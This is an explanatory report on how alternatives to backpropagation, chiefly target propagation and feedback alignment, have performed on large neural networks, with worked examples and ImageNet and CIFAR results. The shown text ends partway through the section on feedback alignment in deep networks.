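# How alternatives to backpropagation have performed on large neural networks, and what that implies for transformative AI

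## What does backpropagation do, and what counts as training without it?

Engineers use backpropagation (BP) to train almost every large neural network, from image classifiers to the language models behind chatbots. For every adjustable number in the network, the algorithm computes how much a small change in that number would change the network's error. Researchers have been proposing replacements since the 1980s, partly because the brain does not seem to learn this way and partly because backpropagation uses a lot of memory and is poorly suited to some kinds of hardware. How those replacements perform on large networks matters for forecasting whether transformative AI (AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution) will be developed with backpropagation or something else.

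Backpropagation still has very little competition. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, calls it the state of the art for training. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) sorted 32 pairings of a network design with a learning rule. Half use exact gradients of one global objective, and ordinary backpropagation is the most common single mechanism. They chose the pairings to cover the field's variety, so the count, if anything, understates backpropagation's dominance in practice. Their main observation is that network designs have multiplied over the past decade while the ways of training them have hardly changed.

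### A layered network and its gradient

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, the activations of the layer below, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W_l$, adds a constant to each result, and passes everything through a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$h_l = \sigma(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l)$$

Here $h_0$ is the input (for example, the pixels of an image) and $h_L$ is the output. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. It is often the squared error for a network that predicts a quantity, and usually the cross-entropy for a classifier. The cross-entropy is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

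Training means finding weights that make the loss small across the training examples. The standard procedure is gradient descent: compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, then move each weight a small step in the opposite direction,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice the derivatives come from a small random batch of examples at a time. For the top layer they are easy to get, because its weights act on the output directly. A weight ten layers down affects the loss only through everything above it, and working out its share of the error is the problem of credit assignment.

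The smallest useful example is a chain of three layers with one unit each, no constants and no nonlinearity. The input is 1 and the weights are $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 3$ and $w_3 = 0.5$. In the forward pass, the activations are $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 6$, and the output is $y = 3$. If the target is 2 and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-2)^2$, the loss is 0.5.

Backpropagation now runs the chain in reverse. Write $\delta$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to an activation. At the output it is $y - 2 = 1$. The chain rule of calculus gives the others by multiplying back through the weights:

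$$\delta_3 = 1, \qquad \delta_2 = w_3\,\delta_3 = 0.5, \qquad \delta_1 = w_2\,\delta_2 = 1.5$$

The gradient for each weight is the error signal on its output side times the activation on its input side:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_1} = 1.5 \times 1 = 1.5, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_2} = 0.5 \times 2 = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_3} = 1 \times 6 = 6$$

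With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights become 1.985, 2.99 and 0.44, the output drops from 3 to about 2.61, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.19. A learning rate of 0.1 would overshoot, giving an output of −0.54 and a loss of 3.2, because the gradient only describes the loss near the current weights.

In a full-sized network the same recursion works with matrices. The error signal for layer $l$ is

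$$\delta_l = W_{l+1}^{T}\big(\sigma'(a_{l+1}) \odot \delta_{l+1}\big),$$

where $a_{l+1}$ is the input to the nonlinearity, $\odot$ is multiplication element by element, and $W^{T}$ is the transpose of the weight matrix, the same numbers with rows and columns exchanged.

Backpropagation is hard to beat because one backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes and gives the derivative for every weight. The obvious alternative is to change one weight slightly and measure how the loss changes. Raising $w_1$ from 2 to 2.01 raises the loss from 0.5 to about 0.5151, which gives an estimate of 1.51 for a true gradient of 1.5. But this takes an extra forward pass for a single weight. Guo, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* that a model with a million parameters would need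 a million forward passes per update. Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, so any alternative to backpropagation has to avoid running a separate forward pass for each one.

### Why look for something else?

The oldest complaint about backpropagation is that its backward pass needs the same weights that carried the signal forward. In the chain, computing $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$ required $w_3$ and $w_2$. The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem, according to *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016). In a brain, every connection from neuron a to neuron b would need a connection from b back to a of exactly the same strength (Li and Benna, 2024, *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry*). Anatomists do not see that pattern. *Assessing the Scalability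 of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) adds that backpropagation needs a separate stream of error signals that does not affect the neurons' ordinary activity, and that known feedback pathways in the brain do not work like that.

Weight transport is no obstacle on a digital chip, because the transposed matrix is the same block of memory read in a different order. It is a serious problem for a theory of the brain and for some unusual hardware, but it gives someone training on graphics processors (GPUs) almost no reason to switch away from backpropagation.

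Backward locking is more of a practical problem. The gradient of 1.5 for $w_1$ is unavailable until the signals 1 and 0.5 exist, and in a deep network the bottom layer cannot update until the error signals of all later layers are ready. If the layers are on different machines, some machines sit idle while they wait. In *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2016) distinguish this from a weaker constraint, update locking, under which a layer cannot update until the later layers have finished their forward computation. A method that avoids weight transport can still have one or both constraints. Target propagation sends down desired activations instead of gradients, but it generates them one layer at a time, so both constraints remain. Methods that send the output error directly to every layer avoid backward locking but not update locking,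 because the network must still compute its output first.

Backpropagation also needs memory to store activations. The three gradients in the chain used the activations 1, 2 and 6, so the computer had to keep them from the forward pass until the backward pass reached them. Al Mubasher and Awad list the memory that activations take up as the scaling bottleneck of ordinary feedforward networks. Engineers can discard some activations and recompute them later, which saves memory but takes more computation.

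Analog hardware is the motive with the largest potential stakes. A physical neural network uses light, sound or electric currents to carry out its multiplications. Such a device may run forward very fast and with little energy, but nobody can simply read exact derivatives out of it, and many devices cannot run in reverse at all. Spall, Guo and Lvovsky (2025), in the *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics*, explain that most groups therefore train a digital simulation of the device with backpropagation and copy the weights across, but that the mismatch between simulation and device then causes errors. Physics-aware training partly fixes this by running the forward pass on the device and the backward pass in the simulation. Guo and colleagues object that the digital computer then limits how far the physical one can scale.

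How much this matters depends on whether physical neural networks become practical. In *Training of Physical Neural Networks*, Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) think such hardware might one day allow models 1,000 times larger than those of the time. They also cite the possibility that devices performing gradient descent through their own physics could use four orders of magnitude less energy than GPUs. But they say that no training method for such hardware had matched the scale and performance of backpropagation in ordinary deep learning. The *Nature* version, *Training of physical neural networks* (2025), still describes the field as small laboratory demonstrations. Analog hardware might also still use backpropagation, since some photonic systems can physically send the error signal backward through the same medium, provided light passes both ways with almost no loss.

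### Four things that "without backpropagation" can mean

People use the phrase for quite different proposals, and evidence about one often says little about another.

In its mildest sense, training without backpropagation means obtaining the same gradient by another route. In the chain, such a method would still arrive at 1.5, 1 and 6. Weight mirrors and the Kolen-Pollack method, for example, keep a separate set of backward weights and adjust them until they match the forward ones. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (2026) sorts solutions to the weight transport problem by whether they recover the true gradient, and criticizes these two for needing an extra process outside normal inference and learning. Equilibrium propagation and predictive coding, which let the network settle into a stable state before updating it, also reach the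 true gradient under special conditions. If a method of this sort succeeded, it would matter to neuroscientists and chip designers, but the trained network would change little because it would have followed nearly the same path as under backpropagation.

More radical methods use an approximate gradient. Feedback alignment replaces the backward weights with fixed random ones, and direct feedback alignment sends the output error through random weights to every layer at once. The usual measure of quality is gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the method's update and the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction. If a method had only the signs of the gradient and lowered all three weights in the chain equally, its alignment with (1.5, 1, 6) would be 0.78. Lillicrap and colleagues note that a teaching signal pushes the network roughly the right way if it is within 90 degrees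 of the one from backpropagation, though learning reasonably fast requires much closer agreement. According to *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem*, the backward weights need not match the forward ones closely, and having the right signs matters most.

Both of these families keep a single objective at the output. Another approach gives each layer its own objective, so no error signal travels down from the output. The best-known example is the forward-forward algorithm, in which each layer learns to respond differently to correct and incorrect examples. *MAN++* (2025), a paper on local learning for vision, treats the choice between global and local objectives as the key distinction. It argues that feedback methods still differ fundamentally from the brain because they rely on a global objective, and that they do not perform satisfactorily on large datasets.

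Training with local objectives can still involve backpropagation. Guo and colleagues observe that each layer's own problem is still nonlinear, and that existing forward-forward systems solve it with backpropagation and gradient descent on a digital computer. Block-wise training relies on backpropagation even more, because it divides the network into blocks of several layers, uses an alternative between the blocks, and runs ordinary backpropagation inside each one. Momeni and colleagues report that a network trained in three separate blocks used 2.8 times less GPU memory, and they estimate that memory use falls roughly in proportion to the number of blocks. But a 48-layer network in four blocks still sends exact gradients through twelve layers at a time, so it helps to check how many layers the gradient crosses when a paper announces large-scale training without backpropagation.

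Finally, one can search by perturbation, changing the weights at random, running the network forward, and checking whether the loss improved. Momeni and colleagues distinguish perturbative methods, which estimate a gradient from the trials and then descend it, from population methods such as genetic algorithms, which use good candidates to generate better ones without estimating a gradient. The perturbative methods that need less computation change all weights at once, so two forward passes give one rough estimate of the gradient. Perturbative and population methods both work without information about the inside of the network, which makes them attractive for physical devices. But a single number has to guide every weight. Lillicrap and colleagues explain that as the number of neurons grows, so does the variance in the estimate of any one neuron's contribution, and learning slows down.

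Most methods called "backpropagation-free" still use gradient descent, but they get the gradient in a different way or take the gradient of a different function. Besides genetic algorithms, the exceptions include Hebbian rules, which strengthen a connection when the neurons on both sides are active together. Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, also trained recurrent networks on a harder version of a digit-recognition task, using a local rule that neither computes nor approximates gradients. A method can also fit more than one of the four meanings. Guo and colleagues' own method gives each layer its own objective and optimises it by perturbation, which removes backpropagation inside the layers too.

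Al Mubasher and Awad use a stricter definition, calling a rule strictly local only if no error signal passes through the network in any form, whether exact, random or learned. By that standard, neither feedback alignment nor weight mirrors count as local. People who disagree about whether alternatives to backpropagation scale can both be right if they count different methods as alternatives.

### The tests, from digits to language

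Nearly all the evidence comes from a small set of image-recognition tasks, with language modelling as a recent addition.

| Test | Training images | Classes | Image size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 10 | 28×28, grey |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 32×32, colour |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 100 | 32×32, colour |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 200 | 64×64, colour |
| ImageNet 32×32 | 1.28 million | 1,000 | 32×32, colour |
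| ImageNet-100 | about 130,000 | 100 | usually 224×224, colour |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 1,000 | usually 224×224, colour |

MNIST is nearly useless for telling good credit assignment from bad. A classifier with no hidden layers gets about 90% of digits right, and the backpropagation network in Lillicrap and colleagues' experiments had 2.4% error, so a method that trains deep layers well can't score much higher than one that barely trains them. Bartunov and colleagues explain that template matching works well on MNIST because a digit such as 7 has a typical shape. CIFAR-10 demands more depth because objects such as trucks have no typical appearance.

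"ImageNet" in a paper's title can refer to a reduced version of the dataset. ImageNet-100 has a tenth of the classes, and ImageNet 32×32 has all the classes but one forty-ninth of the pixels. Papers report either top-1 error, the share of test images whose true class is not the model's first guess, or top-5 error, the share whose true class is not among its first five. Random guessing on full ImageNet gives a top-1 error of 99.9% and a top-5 error of 99.5%.

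A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and is usually scored by its cross-entropy loss per token. The leading companies train their models on trillions of tokens. Adjusting a model that backpropagation has already trained is far easier than training one from scratch, so it matters which of the two a method does.

Al Mubasher and Awad count three things as frontier scale: full-resolution ImageNet with a ResNet-50-class network, a GPT-class language model, or standard reinforcement-learning benchmarks. The ImageNet criterion is generous, because ResNet-50 dates from 2015 and has about 25 million parameters, roughly one ten-thousandth as many as a language model with 250 billion. A good ImageNet result is encouraging for transformative AI, but only the language results come close to the systems in question.

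### What makes a comparison fair

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a training method because it also depends heavily on architecture. Bartunov and colleagues trained two networks on ImageNet with backpropagation. A standard convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, had 63.93% top-1 error. A network that could not share its filters between positions, because real neurons cannot, had 71.43%. In the figures that Al Mubasher and Awad cite, ResNet-50, also trained with backpropagation, has 23.79% with good training. A new method should therefore be compared with a BP baseline, which is the same architecture trained with backpropagation under comparable tuning. The absolute error also matters, since a new method can match a BP baseline that is itself weak.

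A second check tests whether the deep layers contribute anything. It compares the full method with a shallow baseline, in which only the top layer or block learns and the rest stays at its random starting values. If the full method does no better than the baseline, its credit assignment has failed, even if its accuracy is respectable. Lillicrap and colleagues ran this control on a simple linear task, where training the output weights alone hardly reduced the loss. In a deeper network, they also froze the first layer to confirm that feedback alignment was using it.

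Tuning methods equally is hard. Bartunov and colleagues searched by hand for architectures that suited target propagation, then fixed them and ran a separate search over learning rates and similar settings for each method. This favoured target propagation and disadvantaged direct feedback alignment, and they warn that their numbers for the latter are a rough approximation. Researchers have also spent years choosing architectures, starting weights and optimisers because they work with backpropagation, which creates a larger bias towards backpropagation that no single experiment can remove.

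The last requirement is equal compute. Some alternatives need many forward passes or a long settling phase for each update, which a table of final accuracies doesn't show. A better comparison plots the lowest loss each method reaches at each compute budget, known as the compute-optimal frontier. Running time on GPUs is a slightly unfair proxy for compute because, as Al Mubasher and Awad note, GPUs run the large dense matrix operations of backpropagation more efficiently than sparse local updates. A method that needs ten times as many operations for the same loss could still be cheaper on a machine that performs each operation at less than a tenth of the cost, but that machine would first have to be built.

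## How does target propagation work, and what happened when it was tried on ImageNet?

In target propagation, each layer receives a target, a set of activations that would have led to a better output, and adjusts its weights to bring its activations closer to that target. Yann LeCun described an early form in the 1980s, and most current versions build on *Difference Target Propagation* (2014). One motive for that work was that backpropagation's chain rule multiplies derivatives through every layer, and in a very deep network with strong nonlinearities the product can shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large. The method also appeals to people who study learning in the brain, because its feedback consists of activations, which neurons already produce, and travels through its own connections, so there is no weight transport.

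One update goes as follows:

1. The network runs forward and stores its activations $h_1, \dots, h_L$.
2. The algorithm picks a target $\hat h_L$ for the output. This can be the correct answer itself, or the actual output moved slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. A second set of layers carries the target down. Each feedback layer $g_l$ has learned to reconstruct the activations of layer $l-1$ from those of layer $l$, so $\hat h_{l-1} = g_l(\hat h_l)$.
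4. Each layer takes a gradient step on $\|h_l - \hat h_l\|^2$, the squared distance to its target, treating its input as fixed. The derivative involves only that layer's weights, so this is a local learning rule.
5. The feedback layers learn too. The algorithm adds a little noise to $h_{l-1}$, passes the result up through layer $l$ and back down through $g_l$, and changes $g_l$ to make the reconstruction more accurate.

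In the three-weight chain, the activations were 2 and 6, the output was 3 and the correct answer was 2. The top layer multiplies by 0.5, so its exact inverse doubles the correct answer, giving a target of 4 for the upper activation. The middle layer multiplies by 3, so its inverse divides that target by 3, giving a target of about 1.33 for the lower activation. The corrections are −2 for the upper activation and −0.67 for the lower one. Backpropagation's error signals were 0.5 for the upper activation and 1.5 for the lower one. Both methods lower both activations, but target propagation changes the upper one more, while backpropagation changes the lower one more.

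This happens because backpropagation multiplies the error by each weight as it passes the error down, while target propagation divides by it. Backpropagation therefore makes the biggest correction where a small change has the most effect on the output. Exact inversion computes how far an activation would have to move to fix the error by itself, so the correction is large when the activation has little effect. The resulting weight updates are proportional to (0.67, 4, 6), against a true gradient of (1.5, 1, 6). The gradient alignment is 0.90 over all three weights but only 0.68 over the two lower ones. The overall figure overstates how well the method follows the gradient, because the top weight gets the same update under both methods.

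Hitting any one layer's target would correct the whole error. If all three layers hit their targets at once, the output would drop to 0.89, well below the correct value of 2, so in practice each layer takes only a small step toward its target.

Learned feedback layers are imperfect inverses, and their errors build up on the way down. Suppose the top feedback layer multiplies by 1.8 instead of 2. If the output of 3 had been correct all along, the plain method would still set a target of 5.4 for the activation of 6, and the layer would move away from a right answer. Difference target propagation corrects for this:

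$$\hat h_{l-1} = g_l(\hat h_l) + \big[h_{l-1} - g_l(h_l)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the reconstruction error, the difference between the real activations and the feedback layer's reconstruction of them. If the output is already right, the target equals the activation and nothing changes. With the correct answer back at 2, the target is 3.6 + (6 − 5.4) = 4.2, which is half as far from the ideal 4 as the uncorrected 3.6. In classification, the correct output is the same for every picture of a truck, so plain target propagation sets the same targets for all trucks, even in the early layers. Adding the reconstruction error restores some of the information specific to each image.

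### An inverse instead of a transpose

In a full-sized network, let $e$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and $J_l$ the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activations of layer $l$. The two methods then compute

$$\text{backpropagation: } \delta_l = J_l^{T} e, \qquad \text{target propagation: } \hat h_l - h_l \approx -\eta\, J_l^{-1} e,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step taken at the output. Meulemans, Carzaniga and colleagues (2020) worked out what the inverse does in *A Theoretical Framework for Target Propagation*. They connect it to Gauss-Newton optimisation, a classical method for least-squares problems. Gauss-Newton replaces a function with a linear approximation and jumps to the point where the approximation has the smallest error, which can take far fewer steps than gradient descent.

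Target propagation provably computes approximate Gauss-Newton steps for the activations if every layer is exactly invertible, the loss is squared error, the batch holds a single example and $\eta$ is vanishingly small. Even then, the method is a hybrid, because it still uses gradient descent to update the weights so that the activations move towards their Gauss-Newton targets.

Useful networks rarely meet these conditions. A layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 100 discards information that no inverse can recover. The usual substitute is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest correction that would produce the desired output. But Meulemans and colleagues point out that the pseudo-inverse of a stack of layers is not, in general, the product of the individual layers' pseudo-inverses. Because difference target propagation trains each feedback layer separately, even perfect training would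 give the wrong targets for the network as a whole. To fix this, the researchers add noise at a layer and send it all the way up to the output and back before measuring the reconstruction error. They also let feedback run directly from the output to each hidden layer.

The formula also weakens the original motive for target propagation. If the derivatives shrink as they pass down through the layers, their inverses grow, so a network with vanishing gradients has exploding targets. In the implementation from *Target Propagation via Regularized Inversion* (2021), target propagation goes backward through the same sequence of steps as backpropagation and needs the same amount of memory, but applies a different matrix at each step.

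### The 2018 test on ImageNet

Before 2018, researchers had tried difference target propagation only on small images and simple fully connected networks, in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer below. Bartunov and colleagues then tested it on full-resolution ImageNet.

The 2014 algorithm still used backpropagation for one step, setting the target for the layer just below the output from the gradient of the loss. Bartunov and colleagues tested that version alongside a simplified one that sets this target by inverting the correct label, so that no gradient passes from one layer to another. They also compared two schedules for training the forward and feedback weights. The parallel schedule trains both together, while the alternating schedule switches between them after each full pass through the training set (an epoch).

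The set-up somewhat favoured target propagation. The researchers chose architectures to suit it and used the tanh nonlinearity because earlier work had found that it worked better with the method than the more common ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. They left out pooling, the usual way to shrink an image between layers, because it worked badly with target propagation. The ImageNet network had seven locally connected layers (convolutional layers without shared filters) followed by a classifier. They tried each method with 60 random settings of the learning rate and other hyperparameters, though on ImageNet they could continue only the best of the 60 beyond the tenth epoch.

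On MNIST, all the variants came close to backpropagation, with the simplified one furthest behind. On CIFAR-10, difference target propagation with the alternating schedule roughly matched backpropagation in a fully connected network, but it gained little from locally connected layers. The ImageNet results were far worse:

| Training method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Difference target propagation, parallel | 98.34% | 94.56% |
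| Difference target propagation, alternating | 99.36% | 97.28% |
| Simplified version (no gradients between layers), parallel | 99.28% | 97.15% |
| Feedback alignment | 93.08% | 82.54% |
| Backpropagation | 71.43% | 49.07% |
| Backpropagation, convolutional network | 63.93% | 40.17% |
| Random guessing | 99.9% | 99.5% |

The best version of target propagation classified 1.7% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 28.6% for backpropagation. Feedback alignment, which sends the error back through fixed random weights, got 6.9%. This 6.9% is hard to interpret because the results include no shallow baseline, and training only the top layer might have done about as well. Direct feedback alignment has no reported result because its feedback matrices did not fit in 16 GB of GPU memory.

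Bartunov and colleagues attribute some of the trouble to the labels. Each label is "one-hot", meaning 1 for the right class and 0 for all the others, so it gives very little information about what the thousands of activations below should have been. In the ImageNet network, going by the listed layer sizes, the top feedback layer had to reconstruct about 19,000 activations from 1,000 outputs. They tested this explanation on CIFAR-10 by adding 512 extra outputs that carried random features of the layer below. The simplified version improved a lot but still did worse than the version that used a gradient at the top. They reported no ImageNet result with the extra outputs.

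The one-hot problem can't fully explain the failure, however. Ordinary difference target propagation avoids it by taking its first hidden target from a real gradient, and it still had 98.34% error, so something must have gone wrong in the lower layers or in the tuning. Bartunov and colleagues suggest that the method failed on ImageNet because deeper networks need more careful tuning, perhaps with separate learning rates and noise levels for each layer, and because standard design choices favour backpropagation. Their smaller experiments support the point about tuning. Backpropagation was the most stable method across settings and target propagation the most sensitive, probably because its forward and feedback weights must each adapt while the other is changing.

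They therefore thought it premature to conclude that target propagation can't work on ImageNet, and claimed only that it does not work out of the box on even moderately large networks. Two reviewers of Bartunov and colleagues' paper noted that some CIFAR-10 error curves were still falling when training stopped, so a fixed number of epochs may have penalised slow methods. One reviewer asked about the alternating schedule on ImageNet, since it had always done better than the parallel schedule on the smaller tasks. In the published table it did worse, so results on CIFAR-10 did not predict which schedule would do better on ImageNet.

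The backpropagation baseline was also weak, with about three times the error of a well-trained ResNet-50. Besides lacking shared filters, the network had fewer channels than usual and no pooling. Target propagation did 27 percentage points worse than backpropagation even in a network designed to suit it, and the gap would probably have been larger with an architecture better suited to backpropagation.

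### Turning the inverse back into a transpose

The most successful fixes to target propagation make the feedback path compute what backpropagation computes. Bartunov and colleagues had already shown in an appendix that this is possible in principle. If the feedback step multiplies by the transposed derivatives instead of using an inverse, a step towards the targets is exactly a step of gradient descent on the overall loss.

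*GAIT-prop* (Ahmad, van Gerven and Ambrogioni, 2020) derives a version of target propagation from backpropagation. It relies on every weight matrix being orthogonal, which makes each matrix's inverse the same as its transpose, so the feedback path can use either. (In the three-weight chain, each weight would have to be 1 or −1.) The nonlinearity also needs an adjustment, because inversion divides by its slope while backpropagation multiplies by it. GAIT-prop therefore takes a small step from each activation towards its target and scales the step by the square of the slope before inverting.

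Dalm, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) scaled this up in *Gradient-adjusted Incremental Target Propagation Provides Effective Credit Assignment in Deep Neural Networks*. The original version worked on CIFAR-10 with three hidden layers, but with six it reached 14.8% accuracy, compared with 52.5% for backpropagation. The difference between activation and target became too small for the computer's arithmetic in some layers and too large in others. Setting this difference to a fixed size in every layer raised accuracy to 52.0%.

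They then trained a seven-layer convolutional network, adapted from the 2018 study with half as many filters, on ImageNet. Top-5 test accuracy was 26.5% with GAIT-prop, 26.4% with backpropagation and 0.8% with feedback alignment. The angle between GAIT-prop's updates and the true gradient averaged about 10 degrees and reached slightly over 20 in the first hidden layer, which correspond to gradient alignments of roughly 0.98 and 0.94.

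Target propagation has matched backpropagation on ImageNet, but only in a network that performed very badly. The backpropagation baseline had a top-5 error of 73.6%, compared with 49.07% for the already weak 2018 baseline. It also overfitted heavily, with 52.7% top-5 accuracy on the training images and half that on new ones. GAIT-prop reached 46.6% on the training images, where accuracy is a better measure of how well each method optimises. Dalm and colleagues attribute the six-point gap to weight matrices that were not perfectly orthogonal and to the extra regularisation needed to keep them nearly orthogonal.

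The method also severely restricts the network's architecture. A layer must have as many outputs as each filter has inputs, so a 3×3 filter over 48 channels needs 432 output channels, and the network has to keep the surplus channels in memory for the backward pass. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch, can't be used because it can't be inverted. Training was significantly slower than with backpropagation. The feedback path computes its inverses directly from the forward weights, so it depends on those weights as much as backpropagation does.

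Ernoult, Normandin and colleagues (2022) got to the transpose by learning it. In *Towards Scaling Difference Target Propagation by Learning Backprop Targets*, they keep the difference formula and change what the feedback layers learn. For each layer, with activations $h$, they minimise

$$-\epsilon \cdot (r_\epsilon - h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|r_\eta - h\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is noise added to the layer, and $r_\epsilon$ is what that noise becomes after passing up one layer and back down. The first term rewards feedback that returns the noise in the same direction. The second adds separate noise to the layer above and penalises feedback that amplifies it. For the top layer of the chain, with a forward weight of 0.5 and a feedback weight $q$, the expected loss for small noise is proportional to $-0.5q + \tfrac{1}{2}q^2$. This is lowest when $q$ equals the forward weight, 0.5. Ordinary reconstruction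 training would give the inverse of the forward weight, $q = 2$.

They compared this with the method of Meulemans and colleagues on CIFAR-10, using a small four-layer convolutional network. The older method reached 76.33% accuracy, the new one 85.33% and backpropagation 86.34%. With a six-layer network, the new method reached 89.38% and backpropagation 89.07%, a difference within the spread between runs. The best earlier results for difference target propagation on any architecture were 76.01% and, from the 2018 study, 60.53%. On ImageNet 32×32, the six-layer network trained with the new method had a top-1 error of 63.19%, against 62.53% with backpropagation, and a top-5 error of 39.46%, against 38.75%.

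This is the best evidence that target propagation can train a moderately difficult network, and it trails backpropagation by less than one percentage point. But the ImageNet figures come from a single run, the images are tiny, and the network has only six layers. Training is also slower because the feedback weights need several updates for every batch. Ernoult and colleagues left full-sized ImageNet and deeper networks to future work.

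Both modifications close most of the gap with backpropagation by dropping the inverse, which was the distinctive part of target propagation. The modified methods only approximate the gradient that backpropagation computes exactly, and they are slower.

### Where target propagation stands in 2026

Recent surveys reach the same conclusion. Scardecchia (October 2025) says the best version of target propagation almost matches backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet 32×32 but adds considerable complexity. Al Mubasher and Awad (August 2026) say target propagation has not matched backpropagation at ImageNet scale, and the source they cite is still the 2018 study. *Multiplicative learning from observation-prediction ratios* (2025) notes that difference target propagation does not generally recover the exact gradient in deep networks, and that broad convergence guarantees remain an open problem.

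The newest work, *Trust Your Targets* (Castiglione, Buckley and Simpson, 2026), returns to the inverse and argues that earlier researchers failed to exploit the link to Gauss-Newton. Their proofs assume tiny steps, although the point of a Gauss-Newton method is to take large ones, and their algorithms take only one gradient step towards each target. The new method divides the output error among the layers, so each layer corrects only part of it, and then solves each layer's problem almost completely. It measures a layer's distance from its target by the effect on the output, so a miss that barely changes the output is penalized only slightly.

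They tested it on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, using fully connected networks of depth five with 256 units per layer. Final errors were 1.9% and 10.9%, against 1.9% and 11.1% for backpropagation with Adam, a standard optimiser. Their version of target propagation with ordinary gradient steps did badly even on these datasets, with errors of 9.2% and 14.7%.

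The new method needed fewer than seven updates on average to get below 13% error on Fashion-MNIST, while Adam needed about 25,700. Each of the new method's updates takes as much computation as roughly 200 backward passes, so its total is equivalent to about 1,300 backward passes, against Adam's 25,700. KFAC, an older optimiser that combines backpropagation with an estimate of the loss's curvature, needed 2,700. On MNIST, KFAC needed 467 backward passes and the new method needed 738. These totals somewhat understate the new method's relative computation, because it works best with larger batches, so each of its passes processes more examples.

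Every update in this method begins with an ordinary backward pass, and then the layers can work in parallel. The method is therefore more an optimiser built on top of backpropagation than a replacement for it. Castiglione and colleagues describe the experiments as a proof of concept and name more structured architectures as a next step.

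## Can random or learned feedback weights replace the exact backward pass?

The versions of target propagation that worked best were those whose feedback came closest to the transposed weights of backpropagation. Feedback alignment, which Lillicrap and colleagues published in 2016, instead puts a fixed random matrix $B_{l+1}$ in the place of $W_{l+1}^{T}$:

$$\delta_l = B_{l+1}\big(\sigma'(a_{l+1}) \odot \delta_{l+1}\big)$$

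Random feedback weights remove weight transport completely. They seem unlikely to work, because at the start of training the error signals below the top layer are unrelated to the true ones.

In the three-weight chain, suppose we replace the backward weights 0.5 and 3 with 0.8 and −1. The error signal becomes 0.8 instead of 0.5 for the upper activation, and −0.8 instead of 1.5 for the lower one. The lower signal has the wrong sign, so the first weight goes up when it should go down. The gradient alignment is still 0.93 over all three weights, because the top weight's update is exact, but it is only 0.12 over the two lower weights.

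The loss still falls, and with a learning rate of 0.01, the output drops from 3 to 2.64. That is almost as far as the 2.61 from backpropagation, because most of the drop comes from changing the top weight. If training continues in small steps until the output is right, the weights end at about 2.02, 2.96 and 0.34. The first weight has moved slightly the wrong way, and the middle weight is still far from its backward weight of −1. A large network can fail in the same way, with a top layer that learns and lower layers that contribute nothing.

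### How the forward weights come to match the random ones

The method does better when the top layer can't fix the error by itself. Take a chain of two weights that both start at zero, with an input of 1, a target of 1 and a backward weight of −1. The output starts at 0 and needs to rise. The upper weight can't move at first because its input is zero. The backward weight flips the sign of the error signal, so the lower weight becomes negative, and so does the hidden activation. The upper weight then becomes negative too, because that is the only way it can raise the output. It now has the same sign as the backward weight, so the lower weight's error signal has the correct sign. With small steps, the lower weight settles at −1.26 and the upper at −0.79, which gives the required product of 1.

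The same thing happens with matrices. In a network of two linear layers that start near zero, each update to the lower weights is $-\eta B e x^{T}$, where $e$ is the output error and $x$ the input. These add up to $W_1 \approx BM$, where $M$ is the running total of $-\eta\, e x^{T}$. The upper layer's update is then

$$\Delta W_2 = -\eta\, e h^{T} = -\eta\, e x^{T} W_1^{T} \approx \big(-\eta\, e x^{T} M^{T}\big) B^{T}$$

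The lower layer's updates depend on the feedback matrix $B$, so its activations come to depend on $B$ too. As a result, every update to the upper weights $W_2$ contains $B^{T}$. As long as new errors resemble earlier ones, the factor multiplying $B^{T}$ is positive on balance, so $W_2$ grows towards a multiple of $B^{T}$.

*Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (2014), an early version of the 2016 paper, gives conditions under which this process always brings the error to zero. In the shallow networks of the original experiments, the angle between the method's updates and the true gradient fell from about 90 degrees to about 45 (a gradient alignment of 0.71).

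### Why it fails in deeper networks

*Feedback alignment in deep convolutional networks* (Moskovitz, Litwin-Kumar and Abbott, 2018) found that only the topmost layers of deeper networks aligned to any degree. On CIFAR-10, a network with two convolutional layers had 26.6% error with feedback alignment and 17.2% with backpropagation. With nine convolutional layers, the error rose to 35.6% with feedback alignment and fell to 11.0% with backpropagation. On ImageNet, a nine-layer network had 94.5% error with feedback alignment and 45.5% with backpropagation. The feedback alignment result is close to the 93.08% error that Bartunov and colleagues got without shared filters, so the lack of shared filters was not the main problem in 2018.

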